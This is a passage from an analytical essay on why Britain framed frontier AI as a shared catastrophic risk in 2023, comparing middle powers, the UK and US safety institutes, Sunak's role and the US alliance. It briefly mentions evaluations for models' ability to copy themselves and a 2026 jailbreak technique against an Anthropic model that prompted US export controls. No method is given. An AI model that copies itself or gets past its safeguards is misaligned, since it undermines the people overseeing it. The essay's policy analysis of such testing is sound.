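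This fits Sears's argument well but also raises a difficulty for it. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Any scheme open enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other to attack, and any sequence of stages favoured somebody. They argue that these obstacles tended to produce the lack of support in both capitals. If so, the talk of national security resulted largely from the situation, and a better speech about humanity would not have changed it. Sears could reply that the distribution of power is one of his three variables, but that concedes a good deal to the structural argument.

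Britain's nuclear history does not support the idea that middle powers prefer restraint. Britain started a bomb programme before the Americans did, joined theirs as a junior partner, and restarted its own after the war. It tested a weapon in 1952, and France tested one in 1960. Both countries were much weaker than the two superpowers, but they built bombs because they could afford to.

### The ozone layer

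Sears treated the response to the hole in the ozone layer as one of the more successful cases. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The United States led the effort, and the Soviet Union joined it during the Cold War.

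The negotiators gave countries a reason to join by barring members from buying CFCs from those that had not. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Governments tightened the limits to a full ban, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

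American leaders gave up very little to get this treaty. Chemical companies had begun to develop substitutes for CFCs, and American officials estimated that the country would gain even if it cut its use alone. CFCs also have almost no military value, so the appeal to humanity did not have to overcome a national security argument for keeping them. So the treaty shows that rivals can act together against a common danger, but not that they will do so when the danger comes from a technology that also helps win wars.

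ICI, a British chemical company, was one of the big producers of CFCs, and the British government was among those resisting deep cuts in the negotiations before Montreal. Margaret Thatcher took up the cause only later, when substitutes were on the way, and in 1989 she hosted an international conference in London called "Saving the Ozone Layer". By then British industry had less to lose from cuts, though Britain's place in the world had barely changed. In 2023 no British company had as much to lose from limits on frontier AI as ICI once had from limits on CFCs.

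### Objections to Sears's thesis

Belfield questioned how Sears sorted his cases. He found it odd to call the Biological Weapons Convention a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thought Sears had overlooked the limits the superpowers accepted on missile defences, a good example of cooperation between enemies. Reclassifying a few cases matters when there are only about ten.

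Sears counted an appeal as failed if states did not do enough to reduce the danger. Because this definition includes the danger persisting, an appeal's failure cannot explain why the danger persists. Researchers can test whether failures coincide with national security talk, but the Baruch Plan shows that it is unclear which causes which.

Other scholars accept the pattern but explain it differently. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work on nuclear weapons. Its author's online summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons for the failure. First, when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened everyone, and by the time they agreed, governments had organised their defences around it. Second, deterrence makes large wars less frequent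 now but eventually brings a far worse one. People alive today get the benefit while their descendants bear much of the risk, so each generation is tempted to carry on. The author borrows a comparison from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that AI could cause human extinction. They liken competing AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark, who earn more at every rung and do not know which rung will kill everybody.

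In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov attribute these obstacles to a world organised around states, in which policymakers tend to "eternalize" dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change, treating them as permanent conditions. This explanation applies to middle powers as much as to contenders in the AI race, since British ministers also answer to a nation. So does the explanation that voters discount the future, as British voters do too. If these accounts are right, something besides Britain's position in the AI race has to explain why Sunak spoke about extinction at all.

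### Five other middle powers

If Britain's position in the AI race led it to frame AI as a shared danger, other middle powers should have done the same. In 2023 France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India all signed the Bletchley Declaration, and all except India joined the agreement on testing. But they took different approaches at home and in their own diplomacy.

| | What the government did in 2023 | What it put first | Like Britain? |
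|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Led the G7 to a code of conduct for advanced AI | Common rules among allies | Mostly |
| Canada | Agreed a voluntary code with companies and had an AI bill before Parliament | Preventing harm | Partly |
| South Korea | Planned support for Korean large models and agreed to co-host the next summit | Industry | Later |
| France | Opposed binding EU rules for foundation models | Industry | No |
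| India | Ruled out an AI law for the time being | Development | No |

Japan came closest to Britain's approach. It held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and in May its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, started the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the group published a code asking developers to test their most advanced models for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to copy themselves. Like Sunak, Kishida thought a country outside the race could gather others to write rules, and he dealt with many of the same risks. But China is not in the G7, so he never had to decide whether to invite it. At home, his government put more emphasis on using AI than on its dangers.

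Canada had the stronger scientific claim to lead. Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto were both pioneers of deep learning who warned of extinction that year. In September the government launched a voluntary code for generative AI. It also had a bill on "high-impact" systems before Parliament, aimed chiefly at harm and bias, which lapsed in 2025. Canadian ministers thus worried about safety as the British did, but they preferred to legislate and did not build their policy around catastrophe.

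South Korea's government spent the spring planning how to make Korean large models more competitive. It had more to build on than Britain did. Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Stanford HAI counted five notable Korean models in 2025. President Yoon Suk Yeol was keen to host international meetings on digital rules. At Bletchley his government agreed to co-host the next summit, in Seoul, where ministers put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety.

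France is the hardest case for the structural argument because it closely resembles Britain. The two countries have similar populations and economies, and both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. France had also helped bring countries together on AI, founding the Global Partnership on AI with Canada in 2020. Yet in November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, its government joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act. The next month President Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced.

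One likely reason was Mistral, a Paris company founded that April to build large models. Its advisers included a former French digital minister. Mistral gave the French government a company to protect, as ICI had been for Britain in the 1980s. British ministers had nothing quite like it in 2023. National champions do not explain everything, since Canada's Cohere also built large models and signed the Canadian code. France also belonged to the European Union, which was considering legislation, so French ministers had to decide about binding rules that British ministers could put off.

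India's ministers told Parliament in April that they saw AI as a means of growth and were not planning a law on it. In December India hosted the Global Partnership on AI in New Delhi, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned about deepfakes and terrorists and promised "AI for All". He too was using a summit to gain influence, but his theme of access for developing countries was closer to Wu Zhaohui's speech at Bletchley than to Sunak's.

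The five countries were not equally placed. India has far more people and far less money per head than the others, France can act through the EU, and Korea has its memory chips. But if rank in the AI race alone decided the framing, France should have sounded like Britain, and it didn't. The picture had changed somewhat by February 2025, when all five governments had announced an AI safety institute of some kind. They may have seen the advantages of Britain's role once Britain had demonstrated it, or they may have copied a popular model. In 2023 their positions allowed them to take the shared-danger view, as Britain's did, but most chose to put something else first.

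### China, the second contender

If the structural argument is right, China, as a contender, should also speak of rivalry, and its leaders have. Ritchie and colleagues note that London-based DeepMind helped prompt this when its AlphaGo program beat the world champion at the board game Go and drove Chinese investment in AI. In its national plan of July 2017, the Chinese government called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set out to make China one of the world's main centres of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for laws, ethical standards and AI that people could control.

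Abroad, Chinese officials have more often spoken of a common danger. In July 2023, when Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council, James Cleverly chaired the council's first meeting on AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the meeting that governments must not let the technology become "a runaway wild horse". Three months later Xi presented his Global AI Governance Initiative as a contribution to the shared future of mankind.

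China was behind in the race, so it had good reason to call for universal rules and a right for all countries to develop AI. The rules might restrain the United States, and the right would undermine American chip controls. Gromyko's 1946 Soviet proposal for a general ban on atomic weapons had a similar logic, since it would have disarmed only the United States. But Beijing's support for rules was more than a tactic. It had already imposed binding rules on its own generative AI companies, which it did not need to do for propaganda, although those rules protected political control as well as safety.

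Washington also described AI as both a shared danger and a contest in 2023, so being a contender does not determine how a government talks about AI. It may affect what a government is willing to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the superpowers might have struck a balanced bargain more easily in 1946 if they had been equally strong. By that reasoning, the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models could make limits easier to negotiate, since they would not lock either side into second place. But a smaller gap could also convince each side that it can win.

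## Did institutions or individuals make the difference?

In 2023 France was in much the same position as Britain in the AI race, but its government approached frontier AI differently, so part of the explanation must lie inside each country. The rules of government may have mattered, since they determine who can create, fund and direct a new body, and so may the people in charge. The two are hard to separate in Britain, because a prime minister with a majority faces few obstacles to turning a personal interest into policy within weeks.

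### What a prime minister can do alone

In February 2023 Sunak rearranged several departments and created a new one, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, without an act of Parliament. An American president needs an act of Congress to create a department. Congress did not approve George W. Bush's Department of Homeland Security until November 2002, more than a year after the attacks that prompted it.

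Two months after creating the department, Sunak gave it the AI taskforce and £100 million. The taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, chaired by Kate Bingham, an investor from outside government. Sunak chose another outside investor, Hogarth, to chair the AI taskforce, and the UK government promised him the same "agility and delegated authority".

Hogarth had less freedom than that suggests. The Frontier AI Taskforce explained in its first report that the department's most senior civil servant was responsible for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and ministers answered to Parliament for it. But his direct line to Downing Street gave him Sunak's attention. Sunak also gave up one of his own senior officials, Ollie Ilott, who became the taskforce's director. Ilott had run Sunak's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy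 team. Hogarth praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

MPs never had to vote on the taskforce or the summit. The money came from the department's budget, which the Commons approves along with the rest of public spending and almost never rejects.

This way of working can serve growth as well as safety. Ministers used it first to promise "sovereign" AI and then to test models for dangerous abilities. Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister in 2026, has used it for growth again. His AI taskforce has a chair who reports directly to him, and the UK government again cited the vaccine model, this time for transforming public services. Britain's institutions therefore explain how Sunak could act so quickly, but not why he chose to act on catastrophic risk.

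### Power in Washington

Biden had to work through several organisations that already had a role in AI policy. His staff wrote the executive order. The Commerce Department ran the export controls and the standards laboratory, and the Defense Department had its own AI task force and a vast budget. Congress controlled funding and would have to pass any permanent law.

Congress also had the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, created a month before Sunak's technology department. The committee cannot send bills to the House, but it can investigate and hold hearings, and in July 2023 its leaders questioned American venture capital firms about their investments in Chinese AI companies. Congress had no similar committee on catastrophic AI risk, which senators discussed, among many other subjects, in listening sessions with company heads.

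In 2023, people who wanted a tighter chip rule could use an existing statute, office and sympathetic committee, but those who wanted a laboratory to test models had to find a place for it in government. Raimondo put the AI Safety Institute in NIST by administrative decision, which avoided a vote but left the institute without statutory authorization. The Center for AI Policy complained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that this was holding the institute back.

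Congress then gave the institute its first $10 million in the same year that it cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. NIST was already short of money to repair its buildings, and Time's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described the American institute's offices as "moldy".

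The companies the institute was meant to test wanted Congress to give it a legal basis. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, records two industry letters asking for this that year, one in July and one in October. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the October letter. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, tried to establish and fund the institute through a spending bill, and in February 2025 he was still promising to reintroduce legislation, according to Brookings. The proposal did not become law, despite the unusual combination of support from the regulated industry and a senior member of the party most suspicious of regulation.

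Divided government does not explain the whole difference, because Congress still passed the export control statute of 2018 and the CHIPS Act of 2022. When many people can each block a bill, the bills that pass are those most of them already agree on, and by 2023 they agreed about China. That agreement came largely from America's position as the leading power facing a challenger. The division of power therefore explains why a new concern struggled in Washington, but we need America's position to explain why competition with China was already an established concern.

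### What the two institutes could spend and demand

The British institute had much more money than the American one. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, calls it the only well-resourced institute of its kind. Time put its budget at about ten times the American institute's, but that ratio is misleading because it compares £100 million, not tied to any particular year, with a single year of the American budget.

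*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the £100 million as secured until 2030. Spread over that period, it would come to roughly £14 million a year, or about $18 million, which is less than twice the American figure. But Sunak probably did not mean it to last that long, since the UK government also announced his commitment to keep investing for the rest of the decade. Either way, Britain was spending more than the United States, from an economy about an eighth the size. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) reports that Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore had all announced more than Washington, and calls American spending "middling at best" even when converted to a yearly rate.

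In legal powers the two were equal, because neither had any over the companies.

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The prime minister's taskforce | A decision within the Commerce Department |
| First money | £100 million, from April 2023 | $10 million, for 2024 |
| First promises of early access to models | June 2023, from three companies | August 2024, from two companies |
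| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was "not a regulator", would not decide government regulation and would not certify any system as safe. Companies would share information voluntarily. In the foreword, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Since the Soviet satellite's launch in 1957, Americans have used Sputnik as shorthand for a rival getting ahead, but Donelan used it to describe a shock to humanity as a whole.

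Britain's lack of legal powers became a problem within weeks of the companies' promise of "early or priority access", a phrase with no agreed technical meaning. British officials first asked for the models' weights (their trained parameters), and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. According to Time, officials dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake. The two sides settled on testing through the companies' own computers. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, so that nobody could watch the government's methods and adjust a model to pass. The testers agreed not to type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they asked about a harmless one that required the same skills.

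Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told Time that a "purely voluntary regime" made it hard to avoid having to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Still, the institute has achieved a lot through goodwill. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who expected a government testing body to go badly wrong but said that this one moved "as quickly as a tech startup". In 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release, the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. But the institute's powers are still debated. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

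The reporting rule in Biden's executive order gave Washington one compulsory power that London lacked, though it belonged to the Commerce Department as a whole and not to the institute. This makes it hard to explain the difference simply by strong British institutions and weak American ones. Sunak could create an organisation quickly but chose not to seek a law. Biden could not get an institute properly funded, but he found an old statute that let him give orders to companies.

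### Why Britain's China critics could only protest

Britain also had politicians who saw China as the main danger, and they had a good chance to be heard in 2023. In July the Intelligence and Security Committee, nine MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies, published a long report on China. They concluded that Beijing had penetrated every sector of the British economy and that the resources devoted to the threat had been "completely inadequate". One of the report's three case studies covered industry and technology. Sunak replied that most of the evidence dated from 2020, before the government had updated its policy.

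British critics of Beijing also had organised groups. Iain Duncan Smith had helped to found the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, which links legislators in many countries, and Conservative MPs had formed the China Research Group in 2020. Two of the select committee chairs who spoke about the summit, Ellwood and Kearns, took a hard line on security. These politicians had roughly the same view of Beijing as the House committee in Washington.

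The critics had also succeeded before. In March 2020, 38 Conservative MPs voted against their own government over Huawei's place in the 5G network and cut its majority from a nominal 80 to 24. That July ministers ordered the removal of Huawei's equipment, although new American sanctions on the company had given them another reason. The rebels had influence over the Huawei decision because ministers needed to pass telecoms legislation. Sunak needed no legislation for the taskforce, the institute or the invitation to China, so the critics had nothing to vote down and were left with methods such as Truss's letter.

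The Intelligence and Security Committee could investigate and recommend but could not direct anyone, whereas its American counterparts could hold up money. The China Research Group had lost its founders to the government. By 2023 Tom Tugendhat was security minister and Neil O'Brien a health minister, and British ministers must defend the government's policy or resign.

The critics also wanted different things. Duncan Smith told PoliticsHome that China was "a bloody threat", but in the same interview he said he could understand the wish to bring everybody together to set some rules. He proposed building up British industry and skills. Kearns wanted China at the summit and worried that ministers would fail to follow it up. None of them proposed abolishing the taskforce or giving its work to the Ministry of Defence. Their dispute was over who should attend the summit, and Sunak could meet part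 of their objection by keeping the Chinese delegation out of some of the meetings.

### Sunak and the people around him

Sunak had more reason than most British politicians to take an interest in AI. He had studied for an MBA at Stanford, and Ritchie and colleagues describe his Silicon Valley connections as extensive. Gill thought him "in his element" when talking about technology and enterprise finance, and noted speculation that he might one day work in California. Gill also found Sunak's public conversation with Musk oddly deferential. Sunak's admiration for company founders probably made him more willing to listen when several of them told him their product might be catastrophic.

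Who persuaded whom is less clear. Ritchie and colleagues write that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued at their May 2023 meeting with Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit. Time, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reported that Sunak was already planning one. According to Time, he surprised his visitors after polite talk about the economy by saying he wanted to discuss the risks, asked why they had signed the extinction statement, invited them to the summit, and got each of them to promise access to unreleased models.

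The dates in Time's version are a problem because that statement became public only after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two sources may have merged separate conversations. Both accounts also suit the people who probably gave them, since former officials would like to remember a prime minister who took the initiative, and companies would like to remember having warned him. In both accounts, he spoke directly with all three company heads and came away with a promise that no other government had.

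His choice of staff mattered as much as the meeting. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people before they have started a business. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group critical of the summit, pointed out that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, were among Entrepreneur First's investors. Clifford had taken leave from the company. The investments show that he moved in the same circles as the people he was inviting, which is partly why he could get them to come. They are not evidence of what he advised.

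Hogarth, who had wanted to slow the race to human-level AI, had also co-authored a yearly survey of the field since 2018. He wrote that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student Donelan had recruited in April, had "materially influenced" much of the government's investment in AI safety. A student would probably not have had that effect in a large agency with a settled policy, but the department was two months old when Rajkumar was recruited.

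Critics saw a more organised influence. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) traced links between the taskforce's advisers and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members treat extinction risk as a high priority. Its main example was Paul Christiano, who sat on the advisory board. He had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director. The same director later advised Christiano's research centre, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, became one of the taskforce's partners.

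These ties were close and helped decide which risks the taskforce studied first. They explain less about why the taskforce existed, since ministers had set it up months before Christiano joined. The security officials on its board would also have worried about biological weapons without the influence of a philosophical movement.

### The same people in Washington

This network was at least as active in Washington as in Britain, so if its persuasion had been enough, Washington should have moved the same way. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised press findings that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, which a 1970 law allows non-profits to do. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, the senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had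 a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

The funder's records make the operation look somewhat smaller. Open Philanthropy lists fifteen fellows for 2022, at a cost of $2.87 million. Five went to the government, including Heinrich's office and the Pentagon's policy staff, and the other ten went to think tanks and non-profits such as Brookings. Some worked on biosecurity rather than AI. This was one year's group, so it does not contradict the larger number. But most of the fellows were junior staff who could draft a memo for a senator but not make decisions. Open Philanthropy says its aims are nonpartisan, and its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum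 shared its view that AI posed "unprecedented risks".

A fellow's influence could be limited, as it was with Rounds, who thought a pause was the greater risk. A fellow in his office could make sure he heard about biological weapons, but he and most of his colleagues already had settled opinions about China.

The network also included people much more senior than the fellows, above all Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s. He had sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and worked in Biden's White House. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a description of him as a "luminary in the effective altruist community". In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export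 controls and a key executive action" due the following week. He had good reason to exaggerate RAND's influence to his own staff, but if he was even partly right, experts with the same worries about catastrophe helped shape both Washington's most important safety measure that year and its most important measure against China.

RAND researchers were working with the British taskforce at the same time on tests of frontier models, which was the work available in London. In Washington, RAND found an export control bureau looking for analysis and a White House writing an order. Someone who fears that an AI catastrophe could come from anywhere can sincerely support both testing and export controls, since restricting chips reduces the number of laboratories able to build dangerous models. The host government largely determined which of the two became the bigger policy.

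Christiano is a similar case. He advised the British taskforce in 2023 and became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. He took his ideas with him, but in the second job he had a small fraction of the taskforce's money and no direct line to the president.

The comparison is not a clean test, because the two governments did not face equal persuasion. Britain gave Hogarth an organisation to run and put Christiano on its board, while Washington mostly gave places to junior fellows. Institutions seem to explain part of this difference. Sunak could hand over a taskforce with one appointment, whereas advocates in Washington had to spread their people over a dozen offices because power was spread that way. But the constitution allowed Biden to give someone like Hogarth a senior White House post, and he did not.

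Some critics argue that extinction worries were more than one strand among several in Washington. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that they "took center stage" in 2023 and drew attention from enforcing existing laws. It adds that the apparent agreement on safety collapsed quickly once politics turned against regulation, noting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told Congress that regulation was essential and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. "Center stage" is a fair description of the Senate hearings but a poor one of the executive order, most of which concerned jobs, discrimination, privacy and government services. The speed of the collapse also suggests that the network's influence depended on officials choosing to listen.

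### Would another prime minister have held the summit?

Four Conservative prime ministers governed Britain between 2018 and 2023, while its place in the AI race barely changed. Theresa May wanted Britain to lead in ethical AI. Boris Johnson raised the extreme risks before Sunak did. In 2019 he asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators" sent to cull the human race, but Ritchie and colleagues note that he then did nothing in particular about it. His government was mainly interested in AI as something Britain could regulate more lightly than the EU. Liz Truss was in office for 49 days and produced no AI policy, but judging by her letter about China, she would almost certainly have held a different summit, if any.

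Johnson had the same power to create a taskforce, and used it for vaccines. But he governed before ChatGPT, and no company head was telling him in 2019 that the danger was close, so his inaction does not prove that he would have ignored the warnings of 2023. It does show that a British prime minister could speak of humanity's extinction and have no policy on it, which weakens the claim that the country's position was pushing its leaders toward one.

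The better evidence that Sunak himself mattered is his government's earlier policy. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it published a growth-first white paper that mentioned extinction only in passing. It would not have seemed strange if Sunak had kept to that policy. Allies were not pressing for a summit either. EU officials told PoliticsHome that the G7 process had seemed to cover the subject and that they might not have needed another conference. A prime minister less taken with technology could have sent a minister to the G7 meetings, left the taskforce to buy computing for the health service, and still claimed that Britain was a leader in AI.

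This is strong evidence that the individual made the difference to the summit, but weaker evidence of the same for the taskforce's turn to safety. Donelan had stressed safety and reliability from the start, and the intelligence agencies had their own reasons to want models tested for cyber and biological dangers. Some kind of testing body would probably have emerged under another leader, perhaps later and perhaps inside GCHQ, with less said about humanity and no Chinese minister at its launch. A Labour government in 2023 might have put its effort into a bill, since Peter Kyle wanted binding rules. Britain would then have looked more like Canada, whose ministers wrote safety legislation that never passed.

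## How did the alliance with Washington limit what London could do?

Most of the models that British officials wanted to test in 2023 belonged to American companies, and would have under any prime minister. According to the alliance explanation, Britain's dependence on these companies, and its much older military dependence on the United States, limited how far its policy could depart from American policy. If so, we would expect London to have given way when Washington objected.

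Six decisions between 2020 and 2026 help test how far the alliance limited London. Ministers gave their own reasons for each, but several also looked like attempts to stay aligned with Washington. A decision can have both motives, so the order of events and the conduct of other American allies are often better evidence than ministers' statements.

### What each side could withdraw

Britain and the United States have shared intercepted communications under a formal agreement since 1946, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined them to form the Five Eyes. The arrangement matters for AI because judging whether a model could help a hostile state's hackers depends partly on what the intelligence agencies know about those hackers.

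AUKUS, a defence pact that Britain, the United States and Australia announced in 2021, is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but it also covers other military technology, including AI. In April 2023, the three countries ran a trial in England in which drones and ground vehicles used AI models to find and track targets, and they exchanged those models. So British defence officials were preparing for conflict with hostile states in the same year that Sunak invited a Chinese minister to Bletchley.

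The commercial ties are less formal but affect daily life more. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of what British customers spent on cloud services. Five American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

| Tie | What Washington could withdraw | What London could withdraw |
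|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Material from a much larger collection effort | GCHQ's material, and American use of listening sites in Britain |
| AUKUS | Submarine and weapons technology | British engineering and a partner in trials |
| Chips and cloud services | Export permission | Access to the British market |
| AI models | Use by British customers and testers | The AISI's test results and expertise |

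Most of London's options would hurt Britain about as much as they would hurt the United States. A government that stops sending intelligence can expect to stop receiving it, and one that shuts out American cloud companies must find somewhere else to run its hospitals' software. Washington can act with less harm to itself, and in June 2026 it showed how quickly it could cut off access to models.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own employees. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order,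 although Anthropic's tests later produced the same result with every model it tried, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had his officials spend the weekend asking for a British exemption from the order. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to Trump had told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. The Commerce Department lifted the order for all countries at once on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. The order was not aimed at Britain, and Americans lost the models too, but London asked for special treatment as an ally and did not get it.

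### Huawei, 2020

In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, could supply up to 35% of the outer parts of Britain's 5G networks but nothing in their sensitive core. It did so even though the Trump administration had lobbied hard for a complete ban and some of its officials had warned that intelligence sharing might suffer.

In May the Commerce Department changed its export rules so that factories anywhere in the world needed a licence to use American tools to make chips that Huawei had designed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, concluded that Huawei would have to turn to unfamiliar components and that the centre could no longer be confident of managing the risk. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, then the digital secretary, banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove all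 of it by the end of 2027. He estimated that the year's decisions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

Dowden gave the technical assessment as his reason. Trump said the same day that he had talked many countries out of using Huawei, mostly by himself. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, replied that anyone could try to claim the credit but the decision rested on the Centre's advice. Vince Cable later said Britain had done it because the Americans told it to, but he had ceased to be business secretary in 2015 and had no part in the decision.

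London gave way on Huawei, reversing its decision within six months. American warnings about intelligence had failed in January, but Washington then restricted Huawei's supply of chips. This made the company's equipment harder for British engineers to vouch for, so Washington didn't have to convince them that Huawei was untrustworthy. Johnson also faced a rebellion by his own MPs, so American pressure was not the only reason for the reversal.

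The pattern matters for AI because the United States has the same hold over the chips used to train models. A British prime minister who disagreed with the export controls of October 2023 could not have changed what China could buy. But London could still talk to China. Sunak invited Beijing to Bletchley despite reported American resistance, though he kept it out of the smaller group that agreed on testing.

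### The two institutes, 2024

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo signed an agreement for the British and American safety institutes to work toward the same testing methods, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. Later that year the institutes jointly tested two models before release, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

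London does not seem to have given anything up. The ministers said the partnership would let both countries keep up with the risks, and no other motive is obvious. The British institute was older and better funded, so the Americans probably learned more from it at first than it did from them.

Even after the agreement, the companies did not see the two institutes as equals. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who then ran Meta's global affairs, said that spring that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. Meta had an interest in fewer tests, but his remark pointed to a weakness in Britain's position. The companies had promised London access voluntarily, and if the two governments disagreed about who should see a model first, an American company would have good reason to side with Washington.

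### Paris and a new name, February 2025

Britain and the United States first disagreed with an international text ten months later, under new governments in both capitals. Around sixty countries signed the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, but Britain and the United States did not. A British government spokesperson said the statement offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not properly address harder questions about national security. Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, Starmer's spokesperson said Downing Street was not aware of the American reasons for not signing.

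The official reason is plausible. Britain had built its policy around catastrophic risk, which the French had played down, so a British official could have found the text weak without any pressure from Washington. The United States had the opposite objection. Its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill a promising industry, and he had little patience for talk of safety.

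But Britain had not always demanded practical clarity about governance from a summit text. The Bletchley Declaration, which British officials drafted, offered hardly any. Starmer was also due at the White House sixteen days after the refusal, at a time when Trump was threatening his trading partners with tariffs. An unnamed Labour MP told *The Guardian* that Britain had little strategic room to be anywhere but "downstream of the US", and that American companies might stop working with the AISI if Britain seemed too restrictive. Neither government has said that Washington asked for the refusal, and Britain may have refused without being asked.

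Three days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He presented the change as the logical next step for an institute that would concentrate on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and it would share a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

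Vance had promised in Paris to keep American AI free of "ideological bias", and many Republicans regarded work on bias as political censorship. Dropping bias from the institute's work removed the part most likely to annoy them. On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services, so ministers had the goodwill of American companies in mind too.

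Britain cannot have copied the American name, because it renamed its institute before the United States did. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) only in June 2025. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats both changes as part of one movement from "safety" towards "security". Intelligence officials had also advised the British institute since it was a taskforce. Ministers gave way at most on vocabulary and bias, and kept the tests for weapons and hacking that had been the main reason for founding the institute.

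### The technology agreement of September 2025

The two governments signed a broader agreement on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, valued the deal at £31 billion. Biskup and Markiewicz (2025), in *American-British Trade and Technology Partnership*, concluded from this and an earlier trade agreement that Britain was now America's closest partner in innovation, and that both countries aimed to shape global standards for AI.

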